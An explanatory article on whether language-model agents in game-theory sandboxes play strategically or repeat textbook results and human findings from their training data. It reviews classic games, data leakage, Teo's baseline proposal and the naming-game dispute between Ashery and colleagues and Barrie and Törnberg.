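# Recall of textbook social-science experiments as a confound in language-agent sandboxes

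## Language-agent sandboxes and the experiments their agents have read about

A language-agent sandbox is a simulated setting in which several language-model agents interact under a researcher's rules. A language model is a program that has learned to continue text from a very large body of writing. A researcher turns it into an agent by describing a situation in text, letting it choose actions and showing it the results in later prompts (the text that a model receives). Some researchers use these agents as a cheap stand-in for human participants. Others study the AI systems themselves, to learn whether a group of them will cooperate, form conventions or ruin a shared resource.

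Language-agent sandboxes often use games that researchers have studied for decades. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 language-agent simulation studies, counts 104 on strategic interaction and social dilemmas, including 28 on public goods and common resources and 16 on bargaining over a division. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have written about these games for about seventy years, and language models have trained on much of that writing. Agents that overfish a simulated lake may be responding to the lake and to one another, but they may also be repeating a well-known story about how shared resources are overused.

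### How a sandbox runs

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model and the ordinary code around it, called the harness. The harness writes the prompts, processes the answers and keeps track of the state of the world, while the model makes the decisions.

In a simple example, two agents choose between two options over ten rounds. At the start of each round, the harness sends each agent a prompt containing the rules (the options and the points each combination of choices earns), perhaps a goal, and a record of earlier rounds. Each model returns text, often a few sentences of reasoning followed by a choice, and the harness extracts the choice. Neither agent sees the other's choice until both have chosen. The harness then looks up the points, adds a line to each agent's record, and sends the next round's prompts. The model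 keeps nothing between calls, so an agent's only information about earlier rounds is what the harness includes in the prompt.

Larger sandboxes add steps to this loop. In the town simulations that van Duijn and colleagues use for teaching, an agent perceives its surroundings, retrieves relevant entries from a stored log, plans and acts. Every few hours of simulated time, it also condenses recent entries into general reflections. Each of these steps takes a separate call to the model. Where agents share a resource, the designer can add a discussion stage. In the fishery simulation in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), the agents submit their catches privately, the program carries them out all at once and publishes them, the agents talk, and the stock regrows.

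An agent's only contact with its situation in a sandbox is a written description, which may look much like a paragraph in a textbook. A human participant in a laboratory also has the room, the strangers and the money to go by. In many sandboxes the agents are copies of a single model, so they share any habit it picked up in training. A pattern can then show up across the whole group without the agents having influenced one another.

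### The recurring games

A payoff is what a player receives for each combination of choices. The best-known game in this literature, the prisoner's dilemma, has two players who each choose, without knowing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. With the usual numbers the payoffs are as follows, the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
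| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gets you 5 rather than 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if they defect. Because defection is better whatever the other player does, game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperation. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning that it is the only outcome in which neither player can gain by changing their own choice alone. Yet both players would do better at 3 each than at 1 each. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), this argument depends only on the order of the four payoffs, which from highest to lowest must be the temptation to defect (5), the reward for mutual cooperation (3), the punishment for mutual defection (1) and the payoff of the lone cooperator (0). If the 5 is lowered to a 2, the table looks almost the same, but the dilemma is gone because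 the best reply to a cooperator is now to cooperate.

So the textbook solution is to defect, but people often cooperate. In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) had more than 1,900 people play one or all of eight versions of the game for real money, without repetition. Between 28 and 64 percent cooperated, depending on the version and on who took part. The most robust pattern across their experiments was that cooperation rose with the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, even though the size of that gain is irrelevant to a player who reasons by dominance alone.

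In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players play several rounds and can see what happened in earlier ones. If both know the number of rounds, the textbook solution, reached by backward induction, is to defect throughout. Both defect in the last round because no later round depends on it. Nothing they do in the round before can change what happens in the last, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

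The answer changes when nobody knows which round will be the last. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability *p*, and each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. With the payoffs above, a defection gains 2 points once (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). The expected number of later rounds is *p*/(1 − *p*), which is at least one when *p* is at least one half, so defecting then brings no net gain. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium, though only one of many. The most famous strategy for the repeated game, Tit for Tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people play long games with a known end much as they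 play games without one, except in the final few rounds. They cooperate in both, so backward induction describes their behaviour poorly.

In the commons dilemma, each player chooses an amount instead of one of two options. In the version by Piatti and colleagues, five fishers share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains at the end of a month doubles, up to 100 tons. If each fisher takes 10 tons, 50 remain and the stock returns to 100, so the fishers can repeat this indefinitely. If each takes 12, 40 tons remain and grow to 80; the next month 20 remain and grow to 40; in the third month the fishers want 60 tons and the lake has only 40. Each fisher is tempted to take more because a ton left in the water becomes two, but five people share those two, so the fisher who left it can count on only 0.4 tons next month in place of 1 ton now.

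In the textbook solution, people overuse a shared resource until it is ruined. Garrett Hardin named this the tragedy of the commons in a 1968 article about herdsmen on an open pasture. Real outcomes are more mixed, since many communities have long managed fisheries and pastures through their own rules and norms. Theory also allows for this, because a commons that people use month after month is a repeated game, where restraint can be an equilibrium for the same reason as cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

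In a public goods game with four players, each might start with 20 tokens and put any number of them into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among the players. Each token contributed returns only half a token to the person who gave it, so the dominant choice, and the textbook solution, is to contribute nothing. If everyone does this, each player ends with 20 tokens, when full contribution would have given each of them 40. Human groups typically start by contributing around half of what they have, and contributions decline as the game repeats. The game resembles the commons dilemma, but the incentive to be selfish doesn't depend on what others do. A player who keeps all 20 tokens always ends with 10 more than if they had contributed them all, whereas in the commons a player can take more when others hold back.

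In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 10 dollars, and the other then accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither player gets anything. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, so a proposer who knows this offers the smallest positive amount, which is 1 dollar if the game allows only whole dollars. Human proposers commonly offer 4 or 5 dollars, and human responders often refuse offers of 2 dollars or less.

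Finally, the naming game involves no conflict of interest. Pairs of players from a larger population meet, each proposes a name for the same object, and both gain if the names match. With ten possible names, players who pick at random match once in ten meetings on average. Any name that everybody uses is an equilibrium, so the textbook solution is that players agree on a name, but it doesn't specify which one. Van Duijn and colleagues trace the game to Luc Steels, whose simulated agents in 1995 developed a shared vocabulary through pairwise meetings, without central coordination. Human groups in the laboratory can also reach a shared name.

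In the prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game, people behave clearly differently from what theory predicts, so a researcher can at least check whether the agents' behavior is closer to the prediction or to that of people. The naming game offers no such contrast, because theory predicts agreement and people do reach it. This is one reason language-model versions of the game have caused so much argument.

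### How published experiments enter a model

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in a collection that includes much of the public internet, books and scientific articles. Many passages lay out the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and then name defection as the rational choice. Because training raises the probability the model assigns to the words that came next, a prompt with the same payoffs can make defection a likely continuation, whether or not the model compares the payoffs.

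Data leakage, or contamination, occurs when a model's training text contains the material on which researchers later test it. The term comes from ability testing, where researchers worry that a model has already seen the exam. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the same problem with a classic test of whether children understand false beliefs. The stories and their correct answers are all over the internet, so one right answer from a model is weak evidence that it understands false beliefs. Social games are more complicated than exam questions with one correct answer, because the writing on a game includes the theoretical solution, the human results, and a great deal of advice and moralising about both.

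Language models have plenty of text about social dilemmas to learn from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that a Google Scholar search for "prisoner's dilemma" returned 62,000 results in 2025 and that Hardin's article has more than 58,000 citations. *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel 2018) pooled 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with over 3,500 participants. The payoff table above appears with the same four numbers in the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma* and in many lecture notes. Companies seldom publish the full contents of their training collections, so an outsider usually can't confirm that a given model saw a given page, but it would be strange if the model had not seen material this common.

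Models can also recall less famous experiments, though sometimes only in part. *Machine Spirits* (2026), a study of language-model agents in asset markets, gave several models the instructions from a laboratory experiment on price forecasting. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini-3-Flash all named the experiment's paper and its authors. None of the models correctly recalled the size of the price bubble, which had peaked near 1000. Their guesses were mostly between 100 and 300.

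Internet text is also a poor record of what people do, because it reflects what they say online, as Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position*. They add that researchers have mostly evaluated simulations of human participants on the best-established instruments and the most-studied populations. This is a problem here because a model's training data contains a lot about well-established instruments.

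Leakage is a fact about the training text and doesn't by itself determine what an agent will do. Recognition is a model's ability to say which known game, theory or experiment a scenario resembles. Recall here means producing behaviour because the training text described it for this kind of scenario, whatever the present incentives are. Leakage and recognition can both occur without recall. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Ashery and colleagues (2025) defend their naming-game study by arguing that a model that recognises a game may still take the prompt literally and play by the rules it is given. People who know a game are in a similar position. *The PIMMUR Principles* cites a 1991 experiment in which economics students were more likely to reach equilibrium outcomes, and those students were presumably still thinking about their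 choices.

### Why a repeated result is a problem

Safety researchers use sandboxes to find collective failures before they happen in real deployments. An agent that behaves well alone may cause harm when it interacts with other agents, and discovering this in a simulation does less damage than discovering it after a firm has put hundreds of agents to work on something valuable.

If the agents empty the lake, they may be responding to the payoffs and to one another, or they may be repeating Hardin's account of the commons. In the first case, a company whose agents share a computing budget has reason to worry, because the incentives are similar. In the second, the collapse may be tied to stories about fish and pastures and need not occur with a computing budget, since far fewer cautionary stories have been written about those. The opposite mistake is probably more dangerous. Agents that fish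 with restraint because their training text is full of advice on sustainable fishing would pass the test but might still exhaust the computing budget.

A deployed agent has the same training as the agent in the sandbox, so a sandbox result that came from recall could still accurately predict what the agent will do when its task resembles a textbook case. But recall undermines inferences from the sandbox to situations that look different and have the same incentives, and drawing those inferences is usually the purpose of running the sandbox.

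Open-ended sandboxes, where no single game fixes the payoffs, have the same problem. Van Duijn and colleagues warn of "a thin line between emergence and retrieval" when agents converge on a norm. They apply this warning to Project Sid, a simulation of up to 1,000 agents in the video game Minecraft, in which the agents took up trades such as farmer, miner and guard. The interactions were unscripted, but the agents' models learned from text containing many descriptions of villages with farmers, miners and guards.

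When a group of language-model agents does what the textbooks describe, the agents may have been responding to incentives and to each other's moves, or they may have been repeating something they had read. A researcher has to ask which explanation is right and what kind of test could distinguish the two.

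## Stating what recall predicts and what strategic play predicts

A sandbox result counts against recall only if recall would have led to a different result. So before any agent makes a choice, researchers need to write down what recall and strategic play each predict. If they wait until afterwards, they can nearly always find a passage the agents might have been repeating.

### Five explanations

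Suppose an agent in the ultimatum game is offered 1 dollar out of 10 and has to accept or refuse. It might repeat a remembered human result and refuse, since people often refuse offers this low. It might repeat the textbook solution, which is to accept any positive amount. Or it might act out a familiar story, perhaps one in which somebody stands up to a greedy partner. These are all forms of recall, because the agent would do the same thing if the payoffs were different.

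The agent might also recognise the ultimatum game and then reason correctly from its payoffs, or it might respond to the incentives without recognising the game. In either case, an agent trying to maximise its money accepts the dollar, because refusing leaves it with nothing.

Recognising a game and then reasoning about it still depends on memory, but of a more useful kind. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) compares two students preparing for a game theory exam. The bad student memorises that both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma and writes this whenever the game comes up. The better student memorises what a Nash equilibrium is, which gives the same answer in the standard game but also works when the examiner changes the game or sets one the course never covered.

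| Explanation | Reply to an offer of 1 dollar out of 10 | One-shot prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a human result | Usually refuse | A sizeable share cooperate |
| Repeating the textbook solution | Accept | Defect |
| Acting out a familiar story | Depends on the story | Depends on the story |
| Recognising the game, then reasoning from its payoffs | Accept | Defect |
| Responding to incentives without recognition | Accept | Defect |

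In the ultimatum game, an agent repeating the human result and an agent repeating the textbook solution tend to do opposite things. In the prisoner's dilemma, a single agent may well defect in either case, so the difference shows only across many agents. None cooperate if they are repeating the textbook solution, but a sizeable minority do if they are repeating the human result. A researcher who suspects recall therefore has to say what the agents are recalling, because "the agents have read about this game" does not by itself predict how they will play.

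Stories matter most in the commons dilemma. Hardin's herdsmen ruin their pasture, so agents acting out that story would empty a lake of fish even under rules that rewarded restraint. Other stories favour cooperation. In *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, Ong (2026) found that two older models cited Tit for Tat and cooperated when the prompt named the iterated prisoner's dilemma, even after Ong reversed the payoffs.

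The table's predictions for strategic play assume an agent that wants only its own points. With the payoffs from the earlier example, the two players together get 6 points if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both do. An agent that cares about the total does better by cooperating whatever the other player does (6 rather than 5, or 5 rather than 2), so it can reason perfectly and still cooperate. If the prompt doesn't state a goal, the researcher can't say which choice correct reasoning would lead to.

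Offers in the ultimatum game are similarly hard to interpret because they depend on the proposer's beliefs about the responder. Suppose a proposer splitting 10 dollars thinks that an offer of 1 dollar has a 30 percent chance of acceptance and an offer of 4 dollars has a 95 percent chance. The proposer would then expect to keep 2.70 dollars on average from the first offer and 5.70 from the second. A purely selfish proposer who expects human-like responders will therefore make a human-like offer, so the responder's choice is the better one to study.

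Repeating a human result can also mean two different things. If a model recalls that about 37 percent of people cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, then 37 of 100 agents might cooperate, or none might, if every agent makes the most common human choice, which is to defect. Horton and colleagues argue that models behave more like random number generators than like estimators, which favours the first outcome. But when they asked GPT-4 about the fairness of price rises, all 100 answers were identical in about half of the conditions. Researchers should state in the written prediction whether they expect the agents to reproduce the spread of human choices or only the most common one.

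### Outcomes that carry no evidence

Two explanations are observationally equivalent when they predict the same data. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) makes this objection to the naming-game study by Ashery and colleagues. The problem is older than language models. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) quotes an example from the philosopher Carl Craver, in which two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers. Most people don't multiply that way, so an observer can learn very little from a correct answer about how someone reached it.

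A likelihood ratio is the probability of an outcome under one explanation divided by its probability under another, and it measures how strongly the outcome favours the first explanation over the second. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds. The example below uses invented numbers to compare an agent that reasons selfishly from the payoffs with one that repeats the textbook solution to the prisoner's dilemma. In the altered game, mutual cooperation pays 3 each, a lone defector gets 2, a lone cooperator gets 1 and mutual defection pays 0, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

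| Outcome | Probability if the agent reasons from payoffs | Probability if it repeats the textbook | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual payoffs, agent defects | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Altered payoffs, agent cooperates | 0.95 | 0.20 | 4.75 |
| Altered payoffs, agent defects | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.06 |

A researcher who starts with even odds between recall and reasoning still has even odds after seeing the agent defect under the usual payoffs. More defections under those payoffs wouldn't change the odds, because each has a likelihood ratio of 1. If the agent cooperates under the altered payoffs, the odds become 4.75 to 1 in favour of reasoning, or a probability of about 83 percent. If it defects, they become 16 to 1 in favour of recall.

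Extra runs do help in the altered game, but probably less than you would get by multiplying the ratio once for every run, which assumes that the runs are independent given the explanation. Twenty copies of one model that read the same prompt may all make the same mistake, and their 20 choices would then provide little more evidence than one.

The altered game also has to be one where strategic play and the suspected kind of recall predict different moves. In a harmony game, for example, cooperating is always the best move. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested models on a harmony game. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2, which are reasoning models (they work through a problem in text before answering), cooperated every time, while the non-reasoning models did not. This is good evidence that the three models were not repeating "defect"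 from a textbook. It is much weaker evidence that they were not following a remembered lesson that cooperation is good, since that lesson would also have led them to cooperate.

Group outcomes are even harder to interpret, because different individual rules can produce the same pattern. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) addressed this by registering the expected direction of each effect before testing it. They added 23 behavioural rules, one at a time, to agents in four simulated settings. Only 12 of the rules had a clear effect in the expected direction. In a setting where cooperation was supposed to spread from player to player, some rules changed contributions in the first period, before any agent had seen what its partners did, so contagion can't explain those early changes. Most sandboxes already record first-round choices,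 so checking for such changes takes almost no extra work.

It helps to predict the behaviour of single agents as well as the group. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared agents with people in repeated dilemmas on networks and found that the agents matched people in the overall course of cooperation but not in individual behaviour. Recall of the human average could produce that mismatch, but so could many other things.

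### Teo's baseline and correction

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, tries to state in advance how recall should differ from human play. Teo writes a human choice as a classical baseline plus a correction, δ, and a model's choice in a well-known game as the baseline alone:

human choice = baseline + δ

model choice = baseline

The baseline is the move standard theory prescribes for the game. In the ultimatum game with whole dollars, it is an offer of 1 dollar, so a person who offers 4 has a δ of 3. Teo attributes δ to bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's idea that people can't carry out the full calculation and rely on shortcuts. A model that has read the worked-out solution can retrieve it without calculating, so its δ should be close to zero. In a new game, the model has no solution to retrieve, and Teo expects it to deviate too, but in a pattern that reflects its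 training text rather than human limitations.

Since δ is by definition the gap between behaviour and theory, people will obviously have one. Teo's substantive claim is that the gap has a structure, and four tests are meant to detect it:

- Dependence on conditions: δ should vary with features such as the stakes, the framing and whether the opponent is identifiable. Pure noise would not.
- Asymmetry: deviations should lean in the direction that a psychological mechanism such as loss aversion predicts, with a skewness above 0.5 in size.
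- Dependence on the past: in a repeated game, a person's last choice should help predict the next one even after allowing for the state of the game. A model's last choice should not.
- Stability under paraphrase: across at least five wordings with the same meaning, human δ should vary little (a coefficient of variation below 0.2), while output retrieved from training text should shift with the wording.

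Teo also names two results that would refute the proposal. One is a model showing a human-like δ in a well-known game without being prompted to act like a person. The other is a model showing a human-like δ in a new game. Researchers would first have to search the major public datasets and confirm that the game's payoffs and names don't appear there.

Teo's proposal is theoretical, with no new experiments, and the results Teo collects from earlier studies fit it badly. In one study, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 percent of the time in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, compared with 37 percent for people, so it was further than people from the baseline of no cooperation. GPT-3.5 also gave away more than people do in the dictator game, where one player decides how to divide the money and the baseline is to give nothing. Some results do support the proposal. Models play closer to equilibrium than people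 in the beauty contest, where players try to guess a fixed fraction of the average guess, and one study of the ultimatum game found that models with stronger reasoning came closer to the theoretical solution.

Newer evidence is even harder to reconcile with a single retrieved baseline. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports how 25 models played 38 standard games with neutral labels for the options. The models played similarly in coordination and competition games, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. In the ultimatum game, Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 percent of the money, which is around the human average of 40 percent and far from the baseline.

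The last round of the ten-round games is especially informative because theory predicts no cooperation there, while people cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57 percent of cases in that round, which matches neither the theory nor human behavior. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 percent of the time through round nine and then not at all in round ten. That looks like strategic play, but recall could also explain it, since the literature includes the advice to cooperate early and defect at the end. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated in any round, which is the textbook strategy.

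In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1 percent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 percent when partners changed. Agents repeating the human result should show a similar fall, but the largest fall for any model was Gemma's, from 93 to 88 percent. Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions, and Phi's cooperation rose from 28 to 50 percent when partners changed.

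These models were presumably trained on much the same textbooks, so the textbooks alone can't explain why they behave so differently. Affonso found that who developed a model predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did. Developers train models further after the text-prediction stage, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer, which could give a model a general habit of cooperating or defecting. Because such a habit is neither a memory of a particular experiment nor a response to the payoffs, researchers should probably add it to the five explanations as a sixth.

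Teo could reply that the models may sometimes retrieve something other than the baseline, such as the human average, Tit for Tat, or a moral about trust. This is plausible, but it gives up the equation that made the proposal testable. Teo's tests are still worth running, because cooperation rates alone can't show whether a model's departures have the structure Teo tests for. The paraphrase test needs some work first, though. Teo says sensitivity to wording might be part of human δ, which is hard to reconcile with expecting human δ to stay stable when the wording changes.

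### Claims about people and claims about AI agents

The harm recall does to a study depends on the study's purpose. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) distinguishes agents that deal directly with people and other agents from agents that stand in for people in research. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, assess simulations against their designers' stated purpose, and it makes sense to assess the harm from recall the same way.

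Suppose a study makes a claim about people and reports that its simulated participants refuse low offers, as real ones do. If the agents were repeating published results, the agreement adds no evidence beyond those results, and treating it as confirmation counts the same human data twice. If the agents were repeating the textbook solution instead, the simulation would be wrong about people in the games where people depart from theory.

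Horton and colleagues are less worried about this. They use models as tools for studying people, and they argue that a model that has learned the findings of social science and applies them should predict people better. This is a reasonable defence of using models to forecast behaviour in well-studied settings, but it gives much less support to replacing participants in a new setting, where there may be no relevant finding to learn. Horton and colleagues themselves say that results from simulated participants still need confirmation from real ones.

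Claims about AI agents are different, because deployed agents have the same memory as the agents in the sandbox. If an agent empties a lake, the researcher can report this as real behaviour of that model in that setting without settling whether it came from having read Hardin. As with the shared computing budget, it remains uncertain whether the agent would behave the same way in unfamiliar situations with the same incentives. Researchers who want to make that broader claim should say beforehand which unfamiliar case they will try and what they expect to see.

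Even within the original sandbox, recall undermines the claim that interaction between AI agents produced the result, because copies of one model may all start with the same remembered choice. The researcher can check for this by giving single agents the same prompt with no history, or by pairing them with scripted partners.

A real behaviour may also fail to carry over to the next model. Affonso reports that cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3. The classic papers did not change between these releases, so researchers should name the model version a sandbox finding applies to.

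### People who know the theory

Human participants can also come to an experiment already knowing the theory. In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) had students play the prisoner's dilemma for real money, once with each of two partners and with their choices kept secret. Economics majors defected 60.4 percent of the time and other students 38.8 percent. When players could promise beforehand to cooperate, the gap almost vanished (28.6 against 25.9 percent), even though the promises were unenforceable. So what the economics students had learned did not lead them to defect regardless of the situation.

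It is also unclear whether economics students learn to play in a self-interested way, because students who care more about money may choose economics in the first place. *Are Economists Different, and If So, Why?* (Carter and Irons, 1991) compares this selection explanation with a learning explanation. Its experiment used the ultimatum game, although Barrie and Törnberg cite it as evidence about coordination games. Economics students played closer to the self-interested prediction, and according to Frey and Meier (2003), Carter and Irons concluded that economists are "born, not made".

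Later work tried to isolate the effect of teaching. Ifcher and Zarghamee, in *The rapid evolution of homo economicus*, randomly assigned brief economics lessons and found that a lesson on self-interest and strategy moved play towards the textbook solution in the ultimatum game, the prisoner's dilemma and the dictator game. Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues followed students through four intermediate microeconomics courses and found no discernible effect on self-interest. The two results are compatible if a lesson mainly teaches people how to play these games without changing what they care about.

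Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996), in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, looked for selfishness outside the familiar games. They left 64 stamped, addressed envelopes, each holding ten 1-dollar bills, in university classrooms. Students returned 56 percent of those left in economics classes and 31 percent of those left in other classes. With 32 envelopes in each group, the difference is significant only at the 10 percent level, so it is weak evidence that economics students are more honest. But it gives no sign that their tendency to defect in the prisoner's dilemma carries over to keeping a stranger's money. Similarly, a researcher who sees agents defect in a textbook game can't be sure what they would do elsewhere.

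Barrie and Törnberg connect the case of the economics students to the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who argued that social science concepts can "enter into" and transform the practices they describe. People who read a theory of bargaining, for example, may bargain differently. Human baselines are therefore not free of contamination either. Frank and colleagues briefed every participant at length on the prisoner's dilemma before play began, and recruited many of them from courses that taught it. It would be odd to disqualify language-model agents merely for knowing the game. But an experimenter can usually find people who have never heard of the ultimatum game and compare them with people who have, whereas every agent built on a commercial model has probably been trained on both the theory and the results.

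## The dispute over conventions in the naming game

The fullest public argument about recall concerns the naming game, in which pairs of players try to pick the same name for an object. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) reported in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* that groups of language-model agents settle on a shared name without anyone coordinating them. Barrie and Törnberg objected that the agents might only be repeating what was in their training data. Both sides make some good points, but often about different claims.

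### How the agents played

In the main version, 24 agents share a pool of ten names, each a single letter. The program repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points, and if they differ, both lose 50. Each agent's prompt shows both players' letters and the payoffs from its last five interactions, and its total score over them.

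The prompt never mentions a group. It describes a 100-round partnership game between Player 1 and Player 2, although the partner changes from one interaction to the next. It states the two payoffs, neither of which rewards agreement across the whole group, and says that each player wants to maximise their own points. The model then recommends a letter for Player 1, and the program treats the recommendation as the agent's move. The model has to give the letter before its reasons, so that its written argument can't influence the choice.

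Flint Ashery and colleagues also shuffled the list of letters for every player at every interaction, so a model's tendency to pick the first item on a list would not favour any particular letter.

The experiments tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 (all in 70-billion-parameter versions) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Matches were rare at first, then became more common until every agent in a group used the same letter. Groups of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude agents agreed on a letter by about the fifteenth round of pairings, while Llama 2 groups took longer. Llama 3 groups also reached agreement with 200 members, and with all 26 letters to choose from.

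### Preferred names and committed minorities

Some letters won much more often than others, even though all earned the same reward. With the full alphabet, groups of Llama 3 agents settled on A because single agents with no history overwhelmingly chose it. The ten-letter pool did not include A. Single Llama 2 and Claude agents showed no significant preference among those ten letters, but their groups still favoured some of them.

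The clearest data come from a version with only two letters, Q and M. The table shows how often a single agent with no history chose M, how many of 40 groups settled on M, and how many stubborn agents it took to overturn an established letter.

| Model | First choices of M | Groups settling on M | Agents needed to overturn M | Agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
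| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

None of the first-choice figures differs significantly from 50 percent, yet all the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 groups ended on M. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias because it appears in the group but not in an agent's first choice. The evidence for Claude is weak, because a fair coin tossed 40 times gives a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8 percent of the time.

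The last two columns come from a separate experiment. The researchers started a group in full agreement by filling every agent's memory with one letter, then added a committed minority of agents that always play the other letter. Once the minority was large enough, the rest of the group adopted its letter. A well-known experiment with human groups had put the threshold for this at about 25 percent. The thresholds for language-model agents ranged from 2 percent (one Llama 3 agent in 48) to 67 percent, a majority (16 Llama 2 agents in 24). Llama 3.1 groups that started on Q switched to M without any committed agents.

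### The pruning objection

The first of Barrie and Törnberg's two objections concerns what an agent does after a match. In the classical naming game, a simulation with very simple agents, each agent keeps a list of the names it has encountered. When two agents match, both delete every name except the one that matched. This makes that name more likely to succeed again, so they call it trivial that the language model picks it in later rounds. As evidence, they cite a line in the study's code that contains the rule.

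The objection appears to confuse two sets of agents. According to the notes in the *AI-norms* repository on GitHub, the file with that line generates data for the classical simulation, which the researchers plotted next to their own results for comparison. The language-model agents have no list to prune. Each prompt gives them every name to choose from, and their memory records only the last few interactions. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by members of the original team, uses the same kind of memory, in which the newest interaction replaces the oldest when the memory is full.

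The results also count against the objection. The Llama 3.1 groups left Q after fully agreeing on it. If agents had deleted every name but the matched one, this would have been impossible, because no agent would have had another name to play.

Strangely, the reply by Flint Ashery and colleagues does not make this point. They defend the pruning rule as a standard part of the naming game and write that they implemented it accordingly, which reads as if it did govern their agents. They also argue that pruning after a match can't explain agreement across a group, since different pairs may match on different names.

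A milder version of the objection is more defensible. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, point out that the researchers supplied both the payoffs and the goal of maximising points, and that payoffs like these are known to produce conventions. The experiment therefore can't show which conventions the models would form if they weren't rewarded for matching. This objection concerns how much the incentives explain, and it doesn't support the idea that the agents were recalling an experiment.

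### Asking the models what they know

The second objection is data leakage. If a model recognises a coordination game, in which players gain by making the same choice, it may have learned in training how such games usually end and act accordingly. To test whether models recognise the game, Barrie and Törnberg gave them the study's description of it and asked whether the set-up resembles any existing model or theory in social science, what the best move is after a success, and how the game will converge globally.

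Barrie and Törnberg asked 14 models, ten times each. GPT-4.1 marked the answers, and they checked its marks by hand. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. The models did less well at predicting convergence on a single choice, though many did predict it. The example answer that Barrie and Törnberg print, from GPT-4.1, mentions coordination games and the formation of social conventions but not the naming game.

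The test included Llama 3 70B and a later release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet than the original study used, but it left out two of that study's models, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 70B. In the original study, groups of Llama 3.1 70B agents had abandoned a letter they had agreed on.

A bigger weakness is that a model can answer two of the three questions without remembering anything. Under the prompt's rules, matching earns 100 points and failing to match loses 50. Somebody who had never heard of game theory could work out from this that a successful choice is worth repeating and that the players will probably end up agreeing. Correct answers to those two questions show that the model understood the rules, and only the first question requires knowledge of the literature.

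Barrie and Törnberg claim only observational equivalence in their title, but in their abstract they write that data leakage explains the results better and that the models simply reproduce conventions from their training. The three questions support only the weaker claim in the title, because they show that the models had relevant knowledge but not how the agents chose their letters.

### The reply

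In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery and colleagues explain that they chose a coordination game partly because of the leakage problem. They had tried the ultimatum game informally in early 2024, and most models, when asked, said they based their choices on the existing literature. For the naming game, no published result indicates whether Q or M should win. The choice was sensible, but it protects only the finding about which name wins. The finding that groups agree is still just as exposed to leakage, because published studies have already found that they tend to.

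The team also argues that the models treated the game as having only two players. In GPT-4.1's answer to Barrie and Törnberg, "globally" seems to mean "between these two players". The team then asked eight models, five times each, whether they were playing against one player or a whole population, and all 40 answers were one player. Most writing on the naming game is about large populations, so the team takes this as a strong sign that the models weren't drawing on that writing.

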